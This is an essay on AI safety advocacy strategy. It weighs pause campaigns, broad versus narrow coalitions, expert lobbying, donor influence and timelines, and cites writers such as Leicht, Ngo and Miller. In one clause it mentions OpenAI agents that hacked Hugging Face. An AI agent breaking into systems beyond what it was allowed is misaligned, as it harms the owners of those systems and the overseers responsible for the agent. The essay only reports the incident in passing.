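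Leicht's alternative, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), has three steps. Governments first collect information through transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and hire people who can use it. They then build a closely supervised market in independent audits. Finally, they pass narrow laws to fix whatever problems the auditors find. Leicht doesn't say what those laws would be, because he thinks nobody knows enough yet.

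Pause advocates think they already know enough to call for a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply from one of them, asks what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous. It argues that only a global pause would make the risk acceptable and that milder requests have wasted three years.

This is a fair criticism of the plan, since an audit is useful only if someone can act on the result. But a pause would also need detailed rules, even if the slogan is simple. Someone would have to decide which training runs, chips and research it covers, and revise those details as often as any other rule. A movement could leave this to specialists if its members trusted them. Populist movements may also be more flexible than Leicht supposes. One of his readers pointed out that much of the Brexit coalition reassembled within a decade, under the same leader, to argue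 that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader thought this flexibility made matters worse, because a movement whose goals keep expanding rarely produces good policy.

Leicht's main argument against the pause is that, even if the demand is correct, a broad coalition would get Congress to pass only the easy half, a domestic halt without a treaty. Politicians would want the halt in place before the 2028 presidential primaries so that they could claim a victory over big tech, while a treaty would take far longer. He expects them to pass the halt and promise to pursue the treaty later. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. He considers that outcome worse than no pause.

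The pause advocate expects national security officials to oppose a halt in the United States alone, so that the president either vetoes it or negotiates an international one. Leicht replies, more convincingly, that the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years, but not strong or interested enough to defeat it. The pause advocate also objects that Leicht imagines extinction-risk advocates with exactly enough power to ruin things. That sounds contrived, but less so if most of the power belongs to their allies, because a small partner can help make a movement popular without being able to write its bills.

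Leicht and the pause advocate both expect an anti-AI movement to form whatever extinction-risk advocates do, but they disagree about how much those advocates could steer it as a minor partner. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, announced about five months after Leicht's essay, is some evidence for the pause advocate's view.

### Do supporters have to understand the danger?

People who believe that only drastic measures would help have more reason to care what their allies understand. One reply to Miller's post gives the examples of banning private individuals from owning more than eight GPUs and negotiating an international pause with China. The writer thinks such measures are politically realistic only if the people involved roughly understand the situation. They would have to know that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and to automate AI research,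 that nobody has a reliable way to shape what such a system wants, and that competition keeps any one company from stopping. Listeners, even people from AI companies, tend to imagine a much better chatbot instead. The writer thinks talking about unrelated present harms mostly gets in the way.

*Conflationary Alliances*, Andrew Critch's essay about coalitions built on blurred concepts, warns that big-tent politics in general tends to create them.

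Alex McCoy and John Sherman think harms people already feel can lead them to see the larger danger. McCoy told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are the "symptoms", and that the disease is unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. Left-wing organizers like to start with the people a problem hurts most, because those people fight hardest. Few of the people AI hurts most, such as content moderators in Nairobi or women humiliated by deepfakes, are in the AI safety field. Sherman says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because their neighbors would listen to them more readily than to strangers.

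Sherman himself was persuaded directly by the argument about extinction. He knew nothing about AI until he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, which predicted that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone. The left does not always need to be approached through other issues either. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, urged the socialist readers of Jacobin to take the danger seriously, and began with the proposed superintelligence ban and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. But people who read long articles about AI are not typical voters.

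A technology founder writing on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a more detailed case for starting with harms people already feel, using Britain's Online Safety Act as a model. After the schoolgirl Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and public attention moved from bad posts to the platform's design. The law Parliament eventually passed covered far more than the original complaint, and ministers keep adding to it. The founder hopes that harm to children from chatbots could start a similar process, leading to independent testing and incident reporting that also cover frontier AI, but admits that this last step is unproven.

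Extending a law on chatbots to cover models that a company never releases may be the hardest step. The Online Safety Act grew from one harm on social media to other harms online, but a chatbot law would have to expand much further. Leicht explains in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* why allies might not help expand it. A group worried mainly about jobs has no good reason to support a rule on frontier risk if a narrower version would address its own complaint.

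Talking about jobs might not even bring people out to protest. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries with political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages moved people's policy views in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action, and also reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Because the messages were economic, the experiments are a poor guide to how people respond to warnings about extinction. The results are still a problem for McCoy's side, which needs people to act on economic grievances.

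McCoy's side and the writer who replied to Miller may each be right about different laws. A voter who merely distrusts AI companies can support outside audits. But an open-ended treaty that slows economic growth and requires data center inspections would need many people, or at least many officials, who believe the danger is real. Advocates who think audits would be enough can therefore recruit almost anyone, while MIRI, which wants such a treaty, must be much more selective about its supporters' beliefs.

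### Can experts win alone?

Leicht thinks AI safety has two political assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's unprompted support for regulation, and that a manufactured movement would damage both. When a few thousand people call their senators, the senators care less about those votes than about the wider public mood the calls seem to reflect. Calls are much weaker evidence of that mood if donors recruited the callers. Opponents could then dismiss the whole campaign as *astroturf* (paid activism made to look spontaneous), and people who had called unprompted would come under some suspicion too. Leicht reports that senior Trump administration officials already track the money behind AI safety and readily dismiss advice they can link to its major funders.

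Protesters' actions could also hurt experts. Few people know much about AI safety, so a legislator could first learn about it from an unruly march.

Sherman objected to Leicht's essay, arguing that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest danger to their families, and that no mass movement has ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht answered that he welcomes anyone who wants to get involved and opposes only incubating a movement as a strategy.

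That distinction is hard to apply. Michaël Trazzi organized the Stop the AI Race march after a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. His activism seems fairly spontaneous, but he was also a fellow at an eight-week incubator that trains online creators to explain AI safety.

Both sides can cite the experts' record. According to Transformer, their efforts to influence policymakers directly helped produce President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. One supporter of a mass movement argues that moderation gains nothing, because the leading companies fought even California's SB 1047, a moderate bill.

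This goes too far, since California enacted the milder SB 53 a year later. But the industry has far more access to officials than its critics do. The technology founder cites a count in which AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, nearly nine times as many as everyone else.

The balance of money has changed since McCoy argued in the spring that persuasion could never match the industry's hard power. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the main industry super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter. Employees of frontier companies will soon have much more to donate if they sell shares after their companies go public. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Leicht could reply that voters can become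 this concerned without a movement, although the poll asked about AI and data centers in a single question.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) why insider work provokes resistance even when the people doing it have good motives. He calls the AI safety community *structurally power-seeking*, meaning that its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students and tries to keep some research secret. Outsiders can't check its motives, so they look at who ends up with more power. This is sensible, because people often invent noble reasons for wanting power after the fact. The result is criticism of billionaire funding, hostile journalism and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI.

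Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used an analogy to express the suspicion in a survey of AI safety experts. He said that if people terribly worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

Ngo recommends seeking legitimacy through work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power. He also wants advocates to judge officials less by whether they already worry about AI and more by their competence, since capable people will respond sensibly as the danger becomes obvious. His most important advice is to stop trying to *ensure* that AI goes well, because people who feel responsible for the outcome will want to control everyone who might spoil it. Others then resist, the plan goes worse, and the advocates seek even more control.

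Ngo's argument doesn't support a movement that donors recruit and direct, since that would also be an attempt to gain power. It fits a coalition of independent groups much better, because a union that can leave the coalition is visibly not under anyone's control. But a reader who later reviewed the essay thought it underestimated polarization. The reader argued that almost any prominent issue in American politics becomes partisan, so advocates face a tradeoff between public attention and the chance of passing laws, however cooperative they are.

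Two attacks from September 2026 show what Ngo meant. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares outside safety evaluators to what it calls the censorship industry, and attacks METR partly because its chief executive has supported open borders. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses safety advocates of posing as neutral experts while trying to become gatekeepers. It also accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a cartel. It blames the public campaign to "pace the frontier" for the backlash, which supports Leicht's view that visibility invites attack. But neither outlet needed a protest march to make its case, since both targeted evaluators and executives, who were supposed to gain credibility by avoiding street protests.

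### How much time is left?

Joseph Miller takes hope from Britain's abolitionists, who combined lobbying with a popular campaign and won against powerful economic interests. But the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after they founded their committee in 1787, and ending slavery itself took about 30 more. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), a populist organizer who now advises Guardrails Alliance expects the fight over AI to last decades too. A plan that long is too slow for an extinction-risk advocate who expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a lifelong campaigner on inequality and emissions calls popular struggle against corporations and governments "slow going" at best, and doubts there is time for it.

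Short timelines therefore don't favor building a mass movement from scratch. They do favor working with people who are already organized and angry, even if those people would settle for a worse law. Suppose that a narrow coalition could win a fully effective law in eight years, and a broad one could win a law half as effective in three. If the chance of superintelligence arriving is 5% each year, the expected protection, counting a fully effective law that arrives in time as 100%, is

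narrow: 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

broad: 0.5 × 0.95³ ≈ 43%.

At 25% each year, the order reverses:

narrow: 0.75⁸ ≈ 10%

broad: 0.5 × 0.75³ ≈ 21%.

The two strategies are equally good if superintelligence has about a 13% chance of arriving each year, or an even chance of arriving during the five years that the broad coalition saves. In general, the compromise is worth making if the chance of it arriving in the time saved is larger than the share of the law's effect that the advocates give up.

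The numbers are invented, and Leicht would reject two of the assumptions behind them. He doubts that a broad coalition is faster, because ideas shared by the populist wings of both parties seldom win over the moderates whose votes they need. After Sanders introduced the data center moratorium, some moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" to show how reasonable they were by contrast. Leicht also thinks the second-best law would increase the danger. If he is right, no timeline, however short, would justify that law, because passing it early would only bring the harm sooner.

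Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) advises preparing for the period right after the midterms, which has now begun, and passing legislation before the presidential primaries make compromise harder. This is a good argument for having a deal ready, but it doesn't settle whether the deal should be narrow or broad.

An advocate's estimate of extinction risk affects how much harm they will accept from a general slowdown. For people now alive, the five-year delay discussed earlier would break even if it reduced extinction risk by 0.04 percentage points, or by 3.7 points if AI would have prevented every death. Suppose a broad law caused that delay and removed a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would expect a reduction of five points, which is more than even the higher threshold. Someone who puts it at 1% would expect a reduction of 0.1 points, and could accept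 the delay if AI's benefits were modest but not if they were enormous. This person therefore has to care what else the law restricts.

Leicht also sees more to lose because he thinks AI is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. Progress depends on huge data centers that governments can find, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause might end that arrangement, and what replaces it might be worse. The pause advocate who answered him thinks the race will probably end in extinction whoever is ahead, and so sees little value in democracies leading it. Neither will compromise much on allies while they disagree about how well AI is going.

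### Ways to avoid choosing

Advocates can avoid choosing between a narrow and a broad coalition if separate groups take up separate issues. Leicht's favorite example is the youth group Encode, and he thinks similar groups could represent workers or artists. A group that exists to protect artists can't be diverted from its purpose by artists, which removes one kind of movement capture. If the group does something embarrassing, the safety specialists who sometimes work with it suffer less.

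Leicht would go further and split up the safety field itself. *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* argues that an organization allied with displaced workers has to sound skeptical of technology, which would put off the national security officials another organization hopes to advise. Doing both convincingly takes two organizations with different staff and donors. Separate organizations could also take bigger risks, such as starting a pro-Trump AI safety group in 2023, which looks clever in hindsight. Leicht wants experts who report scientific opinion to keep their distance from advocates. He also wants safety groups to disagree in public, because outsiders will believe they are independent only if they sometimes give something up for it.

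The same reasoning applies to money. Leicht wants "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", so that a pro-technology moderate and a left populist can each find a donor they aren't ashamed of. If a handful of organizations receive all the money, opponents have an easy target, and one organization's promises to its allies bind the whole field. He accepts that experienced political operatives will take advice on AI but not on tactics, so donors would give up control to gain reach.

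He also reports the opposing argument that donors should back the existing coalition, because Democrats will drive technology regulation and no Democrat can win against labor, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. That argument looks stronger now that Democrats have won Congress. But a frontier AI bill still needs Republican votes, and a reader who replied in Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement will not influence a right-wing administration.

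There is some tension in Leicht's position, since he opposes donors incubating a movement but urges them to seed organizations. A dozen groups with visibly different politics would look less like a conspiracy than one large campaign, but only if the differences were real. Even then, a hostile journalist could trace the groups to shareholders of the same companies.

The remaining proposal is to cooperate on one measure at a time, which MIRI's objection to bundling also implies. Kremer, who chairs McCoy's group, Humans First, comes from the right. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, she planned Tea Party-style rallies against data centers in five states and found herself allied with progressive safety advocates. On a smaller scale, the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition has brought together an effective altruism group, a student Democratic club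 and two unions of about 1,000 members each behind an effort whose main specific aim is a treaty with China.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's very different groups hold together because they all want to slow and reverse warming, and wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on an equivalent goal. Those critics can support the same bill without agreeing on such a goal, or on much else. But building a separate alliance for each bill is slow, because advocates have to find new partners each time, and it works poorly for a treaty that needs support for decades.

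Some of this planning may be too clever. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that nobody can reliably predict how their words will affect what politicians consider acceptable, because journalists, allies and opponents relay those words. An advocate who accepts this would say plainly what they believe and let potential allies decide whether to join them. PauseAI can do that at a joint march or on its own.

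### What would change their minds

The writer who replied to Miller's post says they would view broad alliances differently if effective, politically feasible policies were ready and lacked only a large enough coalition. The others are less explicit, but their arguments imply what should change their minds.

| Disagreement | Evidence for accepting broader allies | Evidence for staying narrow |
|---|---|---|
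| Is the right policy known? | A broad coalition keeps limits on training in its bill through the final negotiations | Congress drops those limits, or the export controls, to pass a domestic halt |
| Must supporters understand the danger? | People who joined over jobs or data centers later campaign for limits on training | They go home once a company meets their own demand |
| Can experts win alone? | Legislators accept the experts' case in private but won't act until voters press them | Binding frontier rules pass through quiet negotiation, or offices start ignoring callers as paid |
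| How much time is left, and what does delay cost? | Superintelligence looks close and alignment research is going badly | Superintelligence looks distant, or AI starts preventing a large share of deaths |

Congress may provide some of this evidence in 2027, but researchers could study whether supporters stay involved before then. In towns where residents stopped a data center, they could ask people who signed the petitions whether they would also sign one to limit frontier training, then compare their answers with those of residents in similar towns where no data center was proposed. If the petitioners were no more willing to sign, Sherman's side roads probably don't lead people to support limits on frontier training.
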